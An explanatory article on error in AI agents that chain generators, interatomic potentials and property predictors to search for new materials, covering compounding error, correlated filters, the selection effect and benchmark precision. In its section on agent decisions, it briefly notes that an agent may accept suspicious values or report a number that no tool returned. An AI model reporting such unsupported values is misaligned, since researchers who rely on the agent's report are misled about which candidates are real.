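# Reliability of AI agents that chain predictive models in materials discovery

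## Agents that run chains of scientific models

An AI agent for materials discovery is a language model that takes a request in plain language, plans a series of steps, calls other programs, known as tools, and uses their outputs to decide what to do next. Some tools are databases or simulation codes. Others are trained models, such as generators, which propose new crystal structures, and predictors, which estimate a property from a chemical formula or a structure. The property might be stability or the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting. The agent then reports a list of candidate materials. Usually nobody has made these materials yet, and the agent's claim about each one depends on every earlier output.

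Researchers search for new materials by computer because there are far too many possibilities to test in the laboratory. *Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for stability predictors, estimates that experimenters have tested about 100,000 combinations of elements and that simulations have covered about ten million, while basic chemical rules allow more than ten billion materials with four elements.

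Most of those simulations use density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate quantum-mechanical method for calculating a material's energy and properties. DFT works from the overall density of the electrons, which is much easier than tracking every electron's interaction with every other. Nobody knows the exact form of one term in the energy, so practitioners choose among approximations, and the choice changes the answer. DFT also requires a lot of computing time, taking up to 45% of the core hours on Archer2, a British national supercomputer, according to Riebesell and colleagues.

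A machine-learned potential is a model trained on DFT results and used in place of DFT. It predicts the energy and the force on each atom from the atoms' positions. *Materials Informatics Across the Length Scales* (Nasir, Kavak et al., 2026) reviews a simulation of silver nanoparticles on a coated nickel surface in which the potential ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than DFT.

### Why an agent and not a fixed pipeline

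Scientists chained such models together before language models could do it. *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* (2025) describes a fixed chain, built to enlarge a public collection of computed crystals. A program generates a structure, a potential relaxes it (moves the atoms into a nearby low-energy arrangement), a specialised model estimates its stability, and only structures that meet a cut-off go further. Every candidate goes through the same steps, and anyone with the code can rerun them.

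Someone has to write each fixed route, and a new question often needs a new one. Ko, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *El Agente Potente* that the established workflow packages require expertise in several simulation codes at once. A fixed route also can't change in response to its results, but an agent can. If all ten structures for a formula are unstable, the agent can generate thirty more, move to a neighbouring formula or give up on that family of compounds. It can also choose different calculations for different candidates.

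Ko and colleagues measured some of the inconsistency that this freedom can cause. Five times, they asked Claude Code, a general coding agent equipped with instructions for atomistic simulation, to simulate how much carbon dioxide a porous material takes up. The agent considered relaxing the material first in only two of the runs, and did so in one. The standard deviation of the uptake across runs was almost half the mean, compared with about 6% of the mean for their own system, which fixes more of the procedure in advance. The two systems used different potentials and sampling methods, so the comparison doesn't show which was more accurate. It does show that an agent left to design its own procedure may design a different one each time.

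Current systems handle this trade-off differently. El Agente Potente runs standard jobs through a prepared graph of steps, where the language model only plans and routes and ordinary code does the computing. For unusual jobs, a coding agent writes a new workflow. The system in *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts at an earlier stage, with the scientific literature on metal–organic frameworks, a family of porous crystals. Its central agent assigns work to four modules, carries results from one phase to the next and decides after each phase whether to continue the study. ElementsClaw, the agent in *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (2026), calls several specialised versions of one pretrained atomic model. The agents in *MADE* (2026), a set of test environments for discovery,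 can skip the generator and specify a crystal themselves, including its cell dimensions and atomic positions.

### Stability and the convex hull

"Stable" has a precise meaning in these searches, and it is less obvious than it looks. The starting point is the formation energy, the energy of a compound minus the energy of the elements that went into it:

ΔE_f = E − Σ nᵢμᵢ

Here E is the compound's total energy, nᵢ is the number of atoms of element i, and μᵢ is the energy per atom of that element in its pure form. The Materials Project, a large public database of computed crystals, uses barium titanate (BaTiO₃) as an example in its documentation page *Phase Diagrams (PDs)*. One subtracts the pure-element energies of one barium, one titanium and three oxygen atoms from E, then divides by five to get a value per atom.

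A compound with a negative formation energy cannot lower its energy by breaking down into its elements, but it may still do so by turning into other compounds. *A Perspective on Conventional High-Temperature Superconductors at High Pressure* (2019) uses hydrogen and oxygen as an illustration. On a graph of formation energy per atom against the fraction of oxygen, pure hydrogen and pure oxygen are at zero, at opposite ends. Water (H₂O) is well below zero at one third oxygen, and hydrogen peroxide (H₂O₂) is also below zero at one half.

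A string pulled tight underneath all the points would run from hydrogen down to water and back up to oxygen, passing below hydrogen peroxide. This line is the convex hull, which marks the lowest energy that any mixture of the known phases can reach at each composition. A compound's energy above hull is its vertical distance from the line. Textbook heats of formation are about −286 kilojoules per mole for liquid water and −188 for liquid hydrogen peroxide, so peroxide releases 98 kilojoules per mole when it breaks down into water and oxygen. With four atoms per molecule, peroxide's energy above hull is roughly 0.25 electronvolts (eV) per atom.

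A compound above the hull can last a long time if the reaction that would destroy it is slow. Chemists call such a compound metastable, and the hydrogen peroxide sold in pharmacies is an example. Screens therefore often accept compounds somewhat above the hull. The agent that Nduma, Park and Walsh (2025) present in *Crystalyse*, for example, labels a crystal stable if it is on or below the hull, metastable if it is up to 0.2 eV per atom above it, and unstable beyond that, which is where hydrogen peroxide would fall.

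With three elements the string becomes a surface, and with four it is no longer possible to draw, but the calculation stays the same.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find a stable oxide with a band gap near 2 eV. The band gap is the energy an electron needs to carry current, and it determines which colours of light a material absorbs.

The agent first turns the request into a plan, filling in whatever the user did not specify. Here, that includes how close to the hull counts as stable, how far from 2 eV the gap may lie, which metals to allow and how many structures to try. Ko and colleagues describe a search for perovskite-family crystals in which the user set the number of formulas (five), the number of structures for each (ten) and the rule for choosing among them. The agent picked the formulas itself after a literature search.

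The next step is a composition check, which takes a formula and returns true or false, usually by testing charge balance. CuAl₂O₄ passes because one copper ion at +2 and two aluminium ions at +3 balance four oxygen ions at −2. The check takes milliseconds and uses no information about the atoms' positions.

The generator takes a chemical formula and returns several crystal structures. Each is a file that gives the dimensions and angles of the crystal's repeating cell and the position of every atom inside it. Many generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise by training on known crystals, then turn random atom positions into an orderly arrangement. One formula can have many structures (carbon forms both diamond and graphite), so an agent requests ten or thirty.

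The forces on the atoms in a generated structure are rarely zero, so the structure is relaxed with a machine-learned potential. The potential computes the force on each atom, an optimiser moves the atoms slightly along those forces, and the two steps repeat until the forces almost vanish. The output is a relaxed structure and its energy. The atoms settle into a nearby energy minimum, which may not be the lowest one.

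The hull comparison takes that energy, together with the energies of all known competing phases, and returns the energy above hull. This handoff, the passing of a value from one step to the next, can introduce an error without any warning. Energies from a potential and energies from DFT are not on exactly the same scale. If the candidate's energy comes from one and its competitors' energies from the other, part of the calculated energy above hull is an artefact. Ko and colleagues avoid the problem by recomputing the competing phases with the same potential. The Alexandria workflow instead uses a separate model to predict the energy above hull directly from the relaxed structure.

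For each formula, the agent then keeps only the one structure of ten that is closest to the hull and passes it to a band-gap predictor. If the potential ranked the wrong structure lowest, the predictor evaluates a crystal that would not form. This error is silent because the predictor still returns a plausible gap in the expected format, with no error message. The predicted gap also reflects biases in the predictor's training data. Ko and colleagues used a predictor trained on DFT calculations with the PBEsol approximation, which belongs to a family known to underestimate band gaps, so even a predictor that reproduced its training data perfectly would tend to give values that are too low.

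Finally, the agent collects the values, ranks the candidates and writes the report. Tools produced the values, but they now pass through text that a language model writes. Some searches stop here, while others send the top few candidates to DFT. Ko and colleagues reserve DFT for this step in their perovskite search.

### Counting the mistakes

A false positive is a candidate that passes the screen but lacks the claimed stability, property or novelty. The table below covers only stability, as determined by DFT. Riebesell and colleagues tested the 2023 version of MACE, a widely used machine-learned potential, on 215,488 hypothetical crystals, and the table scales their results down to 1,000 candidates.

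| | Stable by DFT | Not stable by DFT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the predictor | 122 | 89 | 211 |
| Rejected by the predictor | 31 | 758 | 789 |
| Total | 153 | 847 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of good candidates in the pool before screening, here 153 in 1,000, or about 15%. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are good, here 122 of 211, or 58%. Recall is the share of good candidates that the screen accepts, here 122 of 153, or 80%. The predictor labels 88% of all the crystals correctly, but most of those are easy rejections. A chemist who tried to make the accepted crystals would be working on an unstable compound about two times in five. Newer potentials do better. The best in the same comparison, from October 2024, reached a precision of 77% and a recall of 86%.

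Precision depends on the pool of candidates as well as on the predictor. The crystals in this test came from swapping chemically similar elements into known structures, which is a fairly safe way to generate candidates. Suppose a riskier search produced only 15 stable crystals in every 1,000, and the predictor kept the same error rates, which is optimistic for unfamiliar chemistry. It would accept 12 of the 15 stable crystals and about 104 of the 985 unstable ones. Recall would still be 80%, but precision would drop to about 10%.

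### Four sources of error

Trained models are the most familiar source of error. If a potential gets an energy slightly wrong, or a property predictor gets a band gap wrong, the error can put a candidate on the wrong side of a cut-off. Stability predictions are especially vulnerable because the energy above hull is often a small difference between much larger energies. *A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies* (Bartel, Trewartha and colleagues, 2020) found that models that predicted formation energies well could still be poor at telling stable compounds from unstable ones.

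The generator and the search around it also introduce errors, even when every predictor is accurate. The generator may never propose the arrangement that the atoms would adopt, in which case the agent judges the formula by the wrong structure. It may also reproduce a known material, which the agent then reports as new. In the search, ranking thousands of candidates by a predicted score tends to put those with overly favorable scores near the top.

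The agent's own decisions can spoil a result even when all the tools work properly. An agent can choose a lax cut-off, skip a relaxation, pass on the wrong file, accept a suspicious value, or report a number that no tool returned. The differing procedures in the five carbon dioxide runs came from decisions like these.

Finally, the reference itself can be wrong. The table above treats DFT results as correct, but DFT is an approximation, and the standard hull describes materials at absolute zero. Riebesell and colleagues add that large DFT screens often use small repeating cells, which can make atoms look ordered when they would be disordered in the real material. The hull is also incomplete because it contains only phases that somebody has already computed. Roughly 33,000 test crystals counted as stable against the Materials Project's hull, but only about 20,000 stayed on the hull once the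 new crystals were added to it. The benchmark still counts the other 13,000 or so as stable, so a predictor gets credit for accepting them.

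## How errors combine along a chain

In a search for a stable oxide with a band gap near 2 eV, the same tools form two kinds of chain. For any single candidate, each step uses the previous step's output, so every extra step adds another chance of error. For the pool of candidates, the tools act as successive filters. The composition check removes some formulas, the hull cut-off removes many more, and the band-gap window removes most of the rest. An extra filter should help here, because it can remove bad candidates that earlier filters missed. How much it helps depends on whether the filters make different errors.

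### Steps that feed one another

Suppose a dependent chain has n steps and each succeeds with probability p. The usual estimate of its reliability is

P(success) = pⁿ

If each step in a chain is correct 90% of the time, five steps are all correct 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. This gives the chain's reliability if the steps fail independently and the final answer is correct exactly when every step is, which rules out later repair of an error (*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, 2026). When failure rates are small, reliability depends roughly on the failure rate times the number of steps, so a 1% failure rate over a hundred steps lowers it about as much as a 10% rate over ten. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate that even at 99% per step, the chance of a flawless run falls below half at 69 steps, though they treat the formula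 only as a baseline.

Independence is the first condition to fail. For two steps, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the exact result:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the chain's success rate is 0.81 + 0.09ρ, which is 81% with no correlation and 90% if both steps fail on exactly the same cases. Positive correlation makes a chain more reliable than pⁿ because the steps fail together more often, so fewer runs contain a failure.

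An obvious source of such correlation in materials searches is that some chemistry is harder than other chemistry. If requests were split evenly between familiar compounds, on which every tool is right 99% of the time, and unfamiliar ones, on which every tool is right 81% of the time, the average accuracy per step would still be 90%. Over five steps, the chain would succeed on 95% of the familiar requests and 35% of the unfamiliar ones, for an average of 65%, compared with 59% if errors were uncorrelated. But someone looking for new materials will probably work mostly with unfamiliar compounds, where the success rate is only 35%.

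The probability that a whole chain succeeds always equals the product of each step's probability of success given that every earlier step succeeded. A band-gap predictor's error rate on correct structures can be used to approximate this probability for its step, but only if the error rate is measured on the same mix of chemistry that the agent will search.

Agents' measured success rates also differ from pⁿ, in both directions. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) reports 74% success on chains of 20 subtasks, where the product of single-subtask rates predicted 41%. The gap arose partly because the grading did not require every intermediate result. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) uses the compounding argument to explain why an agent that called a series of tools did worse than a language model that filled in one structured form. Four calls at 90% each would give about 66%,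 but the best agent in that comparison got 25% of its answers right. Either the calls failed far more than 10% of the time, or something besides compounding contributed to the errors.

The other condition fails when a later step repairs an earlier error. Relaxation, for example, undoes some of the generator's mistakes. If an atom starts slightly out of place, the forces push it back, and the final structure is the same as if the generator had been right. Wang and colleagues model a run as clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, and a contaminated run returns to clean with probability r or fails with probability b. With illustrative values of 3% for q and 5% for b, about 10% of runs avoid failure over 100 steps without repair (r = 0). Raising r to 25% lifts this to about 60%. But an agent has no reason to attempt a repair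 when an error is silent, so r can be close to zero even for a capable agent.

### Errors that change form

An error can also become harder to find as it passes along the chain. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) models this as movement between four states: a raw fact, a figure derived from it, a sentence in a narrative, and a conclusion that a reviewer has approved.

Singh and Pawar tested a chain of four language-model agents on financial analysis. The first extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated ratios and growth rates from them, the third turned the results into prose, and the fourth reviewed the prose without access to the filings. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures just after extraction, shifting most of them by 15–40%. At each of the three handoffs they placed a validator, a fixed program that tests an output before the next agent may use it.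 Their validator compared the numbers in the text with reference values.

| Handoff | Errors caught | Errors that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction to calculation | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Calculation to prose | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Prose to review | 10.7% | 89.3% |

Multiplying the three escape rates predicts that 10.6% of the altered figures will survive to the final report, but the measured survival was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to reformatted numbers that the validators failed to match. Their detection figures suggest a more basic problem, since the validators mostly caught the same errors. The check after extraction caught 75.4% on its own, and all three together caught 76.9%. If the checks were independent, they would have caught 89%. The other two checks stopped only about 6% of the errors that got past the first, so the escape rates in the table are not the conditional probabilities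 that the multiplication requires.

The broader finding that errors are easier to catch early has better support. When GPT-4o judged the text at each stage without access to the filings, it flagged 72.0% of the altered figures after extraction but only 50.9% after review. Without validators, 60.7% of the altered figures survived, compared with 58.4% with a single check at the end. That check was at some disadvantage because no later agent remained to make a correction.

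The rates come from finance and from large, deliberate errors, but the same sequence can occur in a materials search. For example, a predictor returns an energy above hull of 0.03 eV per atom. The agent turns the number into the label "metastable", then into a sentence about a promising candidate for synthesis. A program can check 0.03 against the predictor's output, but it can do very little to check "promising".

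Passing text through several models can reduce unsupported claims. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) had up to three language models revise an answer in turn, each with access to the original question and all earlier answers. Over three models, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, though some of the apparent improvement came from deleting claims. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The results differ from those of the financial pipeline largely because later agents in that pipeline received only their predecessor's text and had no source to correct it against.

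### How a numerical error grows or shrinks

Treating each step as either right or wrong works poorly when one step passes a number to the next. The energy predicted by an interatomic potential is never exactly right, and an error of a few thousandths of an electronvolt may not matter. It is more useful to measure how much an error in a step's input changes its output.

Call the correct input x, its error ε and the downstream model f. Over a small enough range, a smooth function is nearly a straight line, so

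f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + f′(x)·ε

The slope f′(x) is the factor by which the model scales the input error. The model also makes an error of its own, η, so the total is about η + f′(x)·ε. If the two errors are independent, their variances add:

σ²(total) = σ²(η) + f′(x)²·σ²(ε)

In a longer chain, each later model multiplies an early error by its slope, so the error grows if those slopes are mostly above one in size and shrinks if they are mostly below one.

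*UniFFBench* (2025), which tests machine-learned potentials against experimental measurements, gives a realistic input error. On ten minerals, the potentials' density predictions were off by 5.2% on average, compared with 2.5% for DFT. Suppose a band-gap predictor's output changes by 0.05 eV for each 1% change in density. The density error then shifts the predicted gap by 0.26 eV. If the predictor's own typical error is 0.3 eV, the combined error is about 0.4 eV, which is large for a search for materials with a 2 eV gap.

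The energy is less sensitive to small structural errors. Relaxation stops where the forces on the atoms are almost zero. Each force is the slope of the energy with respect to an atom's position, so a slightly misplaced atom barely changes the energy. The band gap's slope is generally not close to zero at that point, so the same slightly wrong structure can give a good stability estimate and a poor band gap.

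The straight-line formula stops working when a step selects one candidate over another. Diamond and graphite differ in energy by only about 0.02 eV per atom, yet diamond has a band gap of about 5.5 eV and graphite conducts electricity. If a potential ranks the two in the wrong order, the resulting error in the band gap does not depend on the size of the energy error.

*COCO* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) states that the expected error of an agent chain is at most the product of (1 + εᵢ) over its steps, and concludes that noise accumulates exponentially. The paper doesn't derive the bound, which contains no slopes and so cannot describe a step that shrinks an error. The bound also equals 1, not 0, when every step is perfect. Jamshidi and colleagues use a more flexible form, in which each step multiplies the previous error by α and adds δ. If α is below one, inherited errors fade and the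 total error settles at δ/(1 − α).

In practice the slopes may be unknown, especially for a relaxation with hundreds of small moves. A common alternative is to run the calculation with a set of plausible potentials and measure the spread of the final answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) applied this to the energies of crystal defects and found that the spread matched the actual error against DFT well. However, the spread does not reflect any bias that all the potentials share.

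### Chains of filters

Suppose a pool holds 100,000 candidates, of which 1% are good. Each filter keeps 90% of the good candidates (its recall) and 5% of the bad ones (its false positive rate). One filter keeps 900 of the 1,000 good candidates and 4,950 of the 99,000 bad ones, so 900 of the 5,850 candidates it keeps are good, a precision of 15%.

If a second filter makes its mistakes independently of the first, it keeps 90% of the 900 good candidates and 5% of the 4,950 bad ones. That leaves 810 good candidates and about 248 bad ones, which raises precision to 77%. Each independent filter multiplies the ratio of good to bad candidates by 0.90/0.05, or 18. The ratio starts at 1 to 99 and rises to 18 to 99 after one filter, 324 to 99 after two, and 5,832 to 99 after three.

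| Filters | Good kept | Bad kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 900 | 4,950 | 15% | 90% |
| Two, independent | 810 | 248 | 77% | 81% |
| Three, independent | 729 | 12 | 98% | 73% |
| Two, identical errors | 900 | 4,950 | 15% | 90% |
| Two, half the false positives shared | 810 | 2,599 | 24% | 81% |
| Three, the same half shared by all | 729 | 2,481 | 23% | 73% |

Adding filters raises precision but lowers recall. A good candidate has to pass every filter, so if each of n independent filters passes 90% of good candidates, its chance of passing them all is 0.9ⁿ, the same formula as for a dependent chain. Three filters would reject 271 of the 1,000 good materials. This loss tends to go unnoticed because rejected candidates aren't usually followed up. Looser cut-offs would keep some of these materials but let through more false positives.

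The lower half of the table shows results for filters whose errors overlap. A filter that repeats every earlier error changes nothing, and precision stays at 15%. The half-shared case is more realistic, but precision still reaches only 24%. Of the 4,950 false positives from the first filter, 2,475 are certain to pass the second, and 5% of the other 2,475 also pass. A third filter that shares the same false positives lowers precision slightly, because it rejects more good candidates while letting those false positives through.

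Testing each filter separately would not reveal the difference. In the half-shared case, the second filter can still have a false positive rate of exactly 5% over all 99,000 bad candidates. It accepts 52.5% of the bad candidates that the first filter accepted and only 2.5% of the rest. Wang and colleagues express the point as a rule for any two checks:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

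The probability that both filters err is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, if their errors are independent, but about ten times as high (0.05 × 0.525, or 2.6%) if half their errors are shared.

A researcher could measure the second factor directly by running the second filter on, say, 200 crystals that the first filter accepted and DFT found unstable. If the second filter accepts about 10 of them, the errors are close to independent, while if it accepts about 105, the 24% row of the table applies.

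### Why filters share errors

Different machine-learned potentials can share errors mainly because they share training data. Many are trained on relaxation runs from the Materials Project, which contain few structures far from an energy minimum. *MatCalc* (2026), a system for calculating material properties and comparing potentials, describes the known result that such potentials make the energy surface too soft, underestimating both its curvature and the energies of structures away from equilibrium. Two potentials with different designs can then have errors in the same direction for the same unusual crystal, so if one makes the crystal look too stable, the other may well seem to confirm it.

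Gaps in the training data also make errors depend on which elements are bonded. *UniFFBench* found low errors for bonds involving oxygen in every potential it tested. Errors were mostly higher for pairs of elements that are rare in a widely used set of Materials Project training data, though the relation was noisy. A second potential is therefore a weaker check on a compound of rarely paired elements than on an ordinary oxide, for which the first potential was probably right anyway.

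Models trained on the same data can still make different errors, as two potentials with different designs did in *MatCalc*'s tests on elemental crystals. One of them, QET, had the lowest error of any model for one measure of stiffness but a large error of 645 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) in another property. A different design can therefore make errors partly independent, but the degree of independence should be measured for each property of interest.

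A DFT calculation at the end of the chain is a stronger check because it doesn't rely on the potential's fit, but it catches only the errors that DFT doesn't share. Many training sets use PBE, a common approximation within DFT that binds atoms too weakly. *MatCalc* found the same underbinding in potentials trained on PBE data, and less of it in potentials trained on a newer approximation, r²SCAN. A PBE calculation would catch a potential's departures from PBE, but it would repeat PBE's own errors. *Errors that matter* (2026) notes that most error estimates indicate how closely a potential matches its DFT reference, whereas a chemist needs the error against experiment. The paper combined potentials that estimate their own uncertainty with a range of DFT approximations calibrated on experimental data.

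DFT databases also differ from one another. Hart and Pursley (2026), in *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?*, compared potentials on 1.45 million ordered compounds of metals, using a database that none of the potentials had trained on. For half the structures, three large databases agreed to within 6–8 meV per atom, but a minority differed by far more, which raised the average difference to 16–30 meV per atom. This limits how accurately a potential's error can be measured. Testing a potential against its own training database will also tend to understate its error.

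The problem extends to checks by language models. Lin and colleagues warn that agents with a shared training history may agree because they make the same errors. *COCO* therefore uses a different kind of model to monitor each agent's work. This is sensible, but models with different architectures can still make the same mistakes.

### The selection effect

Even a single predictor with no overall bias produces misleading results once someone picks its best predictions. This follows from simple probability, so it also happens with good data and a careful agent.

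Let T be a candidate's true energy above hull and P the predicted value. Suppose that true values across the pool follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The predictor adds an error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, independent of T. Among candidates with a given prediction P, how likely is each true value T? By Bayes' rule, the answer is proportional to how common T is in the pool, times how likely the predictor is to make an error of P − T:

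p(T | P) ∝ exp[−(T − μ)²/2τ²] × exp[−(P − T)²/2σ²]

The product of two bell curves is another bell curve. Collecting the terms in T gives its mean and variance:

E[T | P] = μ + k(P − μ)

Var[T | P] = kσ²

k = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Because k is less than one, the expected true value always lies between the prediction and the pool's average.

Suppose a pool of candidates has a mean of 150 meV per atom and a spread of 100, and the predictor has a typical error of 30. Then k is 10,000/10,900, or 0.917. If the predictor returns −20 for a candidate and is right, the crystal lies below the hull of known phases and is a new stable compound. But the expected true value is 150 − 0.917 × 170, or about −6, with a standard deviation of about 29, so the chance that the true value is below zero is only 58%.

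This happens because good candidates are scarce. A crystal predicted at −20 could have a true value of +10 and an error of −30, or a true value of −50 and an error of +30. The two errors are equally likely, but crystals at +10 are nearly three times as common in this pool as crystals at −50, so the model overrates more of the candidates it places at −20 than it underrates.

A larger error makes the effect much stronger. If the predictor's typical error were 60 meV instead of 30, the expected true value at a prediction of −20 would be +25, and the chance of stability would drop to 31%. Searching a larger pool also strengthens the effect. With the original 30 meV error, the candidate with the lowest prediction out of 10 is on average 13 meV per atom less stable than predicted, and the lowest out of 1,000 is 28 meV less stable. Real pools probably have fewer compounds far below the hull than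 a bell curve implies, which would make an extremely low prediction even more likely to be an error.

The effect also appears when an agent generates ten structures for one formula and keeps the one with the lowest predicted energy. If all ten had the same true energy and the predictor's errors were independent, the lowest prediction would be about 46 meV below the true energy on average. Errors for similar structures tend to have the same sign, so the real gap is likely to be smaller.

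A predictor's average error on a benchmark can be zero despite this effect. The effect appears at the next check, where accurate calculations on many candidates predicted at −20 would average about −6. That gap alone would not mean the predictor was biased.

A second predictor with independent errors of the same size would also return about −6 on average. If it shared all of the first predictor's errors, it would return −20 every time and seem to confirm the discovery. When both predictors return −20 for a crystal, the chance that the crystal is stable rises from 58% to 73% if their errors are independent, but stays at 58% if their errors are identical.

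## False positives from property and stability predictors

After relaxing a structure and predicting its energy above hull, a stability screen accepts the crystal if that energy is at or below a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is zero, the crystal's true energy above hull is d, and the predictor's error is ε. The screen accepts the crystal when

d + ε ≤ 0

An unstable crystal has an energy d above the hull, so it becomes a false positive when the predictor underestimates its energy by at least d. An error of −30 meV per atom doesn't change the classification of a crystal 200 meV per atom above the hull, but it makes a crystal at 20 meV per atom a false positive.

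The number of false positives therefore depends on how many crystals lie just above the cut-off. Suppose there are n crystals per meV in that region, evenly spread, and the predictor is as likely to err upwards as downwards. Adding up the chance of a large enough underestimate at every distance gives

expected false positives = n × (mean absolute error) / 2

where the mean absolute error is the average size of the error, ignoring its sign. Take a pool of 10,000 crystals, 1,500 of them stable, and a predictor with a mean absolute error of 20 meV. With 20 crystals per meV on both sides of the cut-off, the screen accepts about 200 unstable crystals and loses about 200 stable ones, for a precision of 87%. With 40 crystals per meV, precision drops to about 73%, although the predictor is the same.

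A lower average error can come with more false positives. Riebesell and colleagues tested two versions of a neural network called CGCNN. Extra training on distorted structures cut its mean absolute error from 138 to 113 meV per atom, but its precision fell from 44% to 39%. The retrained version placed more crystals close to the hull, where a small error is enough to change whether a crystal is classified as stable.

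### What Matbench Discovery measures

Matbench Discovery imitates a real search. Its candidates came from five rounds of element substitution, with the stable products of each round used as starting points for the next. Riebesell and colleagues removed duplicates and crystals already in the Materials Project. A predictor must predict the relaxed crystal's distance from the hull using only the unrelaxed structure.

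Besides precision and recall, the benchmark reports two combined measures. The F1 score is high only if both precision and recall are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The discovery acceleration factor (DAF) compares the screen with picking crystals at random:

DAF = precision / base rate

About 15.3% of the test crystals are stable, so a perfect screen would have a DAF of 6.5. Because this maximum depends on the share of stable crystals in the pool, DAFs from different searches aren't comparable.

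The first release compared 13 models. The six machine-learned potentials ranked highest, with F1 scores of 0.57 to 0.82, while the seven models trained only on energies scored 0.33 to 0.57. All 13 classified more crystals as stable than actually were, with an excess of 38% for MACE. Riebesell and colleagues suspected the training data, because the Materials Project contains an unusually high share of stable materials, and a model trained on it may predict low energies even for poor arrangements of atoms.

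The leaderboard that Riebesell and colleagues maintain supports this explanation. The table compares some of the leaderboard's entries as of late November 2026 with two models from the first release.

| Model | Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | DAF | Mean absolute error (meV/atom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voronoi random forest | Materials Project | 24% | 54% | 0.333 | 1.6 | 148 |
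| MACE-MP-0 (2023) | Materials Project | 58% | 80% | 0.669 | 3.8 | 57 |
| EquiformerV3 + DeNS (2026) | Materials Project | 84% | 89% | 0.863 | 5.5 | 29 |
| EquiformerV3 + DeNS (2026) | Materials Project, Alexandria, OMat24 | 93% | 93% | 0.931 | 6.1 | 18 |
| DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT (2026) | The same, plus vibration data | 93% | 94% | 0.935 | 6.1 | 17 |

The two EquiformerV3 rows show the same design trained on different data. Training on the larger dataset, which includes many more high-energy structures, cut the share of false positives among accepted crystals from 16% to 7% and nearly eliminated the model's tendency to accept too many crystals.

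DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT leads the overall ranking, which also counts relaxed geometry and heat conduction. The leader changes often. In February 2026, the Swiss university EPFL announced in *A New Reference Model for Machine-Learning–Driven Materials Discovery* (2026) that its model PET-OAM-XL had reached first place. By late November the model had fallen to eighth, but its precision was still within half a percentage point of the leader's, so the stability test now barely distinguishes the best models.

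A search in less familiar chemistry would still produce many false positives. The leading model accepts about 1.3% of the unstable crystals in the benchmark. At the same error rates, in a pool with only 15 stable crystals per 1,000, it would accept 14 stable crystals and about 12 unstable ones. Its precision would be 53%, far better than the 10% for the 2023 version of MACE, but nearly half of the crystals it accepted would still be unstable.

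The average error also hides some very large ones. In *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models*, Barroso-Luque, Shuaibi and colleagues (2024) report a mean absolute error of 18 meV per atom for one of their best models. Its root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, is 67 meV per atom, but would be about 23 if the errors followed a bell curve. A few crystals must therefore have errors of hundreds of meV per atom, and the selection effect moves those with underestimated energies towards the top of a ranked list. This does little harm when good candidates are plentiful. For example, about 97% of the 10,000 crystals ranked most stable by the best model in the benchmark's first release were stable.

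The models' errors also overlapped heavily in the first release. All six potentials were wrong together on 4% of examples, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 if their errors had been independent. Riebesell and colleagues, however, cite the 4% figure among the signs that the models make meaningfully different predictions.

These scores apply to one way of calculating stability. Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* explains that the benchmark compares each predicted energy with a hull built from DFT energies, so a model's systematic errors don't cancel. If an agent recomputes the energies of the competing phases with the same potential, as Ko and colleagues did, part of any error common to the candidate and those phases cancels. The benchmark's precision doesn't measure how well that procedure works.

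### Structures unlike the training data

Barroso-Luque and colleagues held back several kinds of structure from OMat24, a collection of 118 million DFT calculations, to see which were hardest to predict. Models trained on the rest made larger errors on unfamiliar arrangements of atoms than on new compositions or new combinations of elements. A prediction for a new oxide in a common structure type is therefore safer than one for familiar elements in a new arrangement produced by a generator.

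The choice of training examples matters as much as their number. Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, cite an earlier CGCNN model trained only on experimentally known stable materials. Its error was six times as large on hypothetical crystals. Its training data included few unstable compounds, and a screen's main task is to recognise them.

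### Energy surfaces that are too soft

Near a stable structure, the energy rises roughly as ½kx², like the height of a ball in a bowl, where x is the distance an atom has moved and k is the curvature of the bowl. Deng and colleagues found that three universal potentials (M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0) systematically underestimated this curvature. They simulated 1,000 compounds at high temperature and plotted the predicted forces against DFT forces. An unbiased potential would give a slope of one, but for over 90% of the compounds the slope was below one in all three models.

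Deng and colleagues attribute this softening to the shortage of high-energy structures in relaxation data. The resulting error may be minor for a relaxed crystal of a familiar type, but it matters more for surfaces, defects, mixtures and moving atoms. In a test on mixtures of magnesium and calcium oxides, the potentials underestimated the mixing energy, which would make the mixtures look more stable than they are.

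A search for battery materials would also pick up false positives. Deng and colleagues tested the potentials on the energy barriers that magnesium ions must cross to move through 110 crystal structures. The average errors were 0.30 to 0.49 eV, and most of the errors were underestimates. At room temperature, a barrier that is 0.30 eV too low makes the predicted hopping rate about 100,000 times too high.

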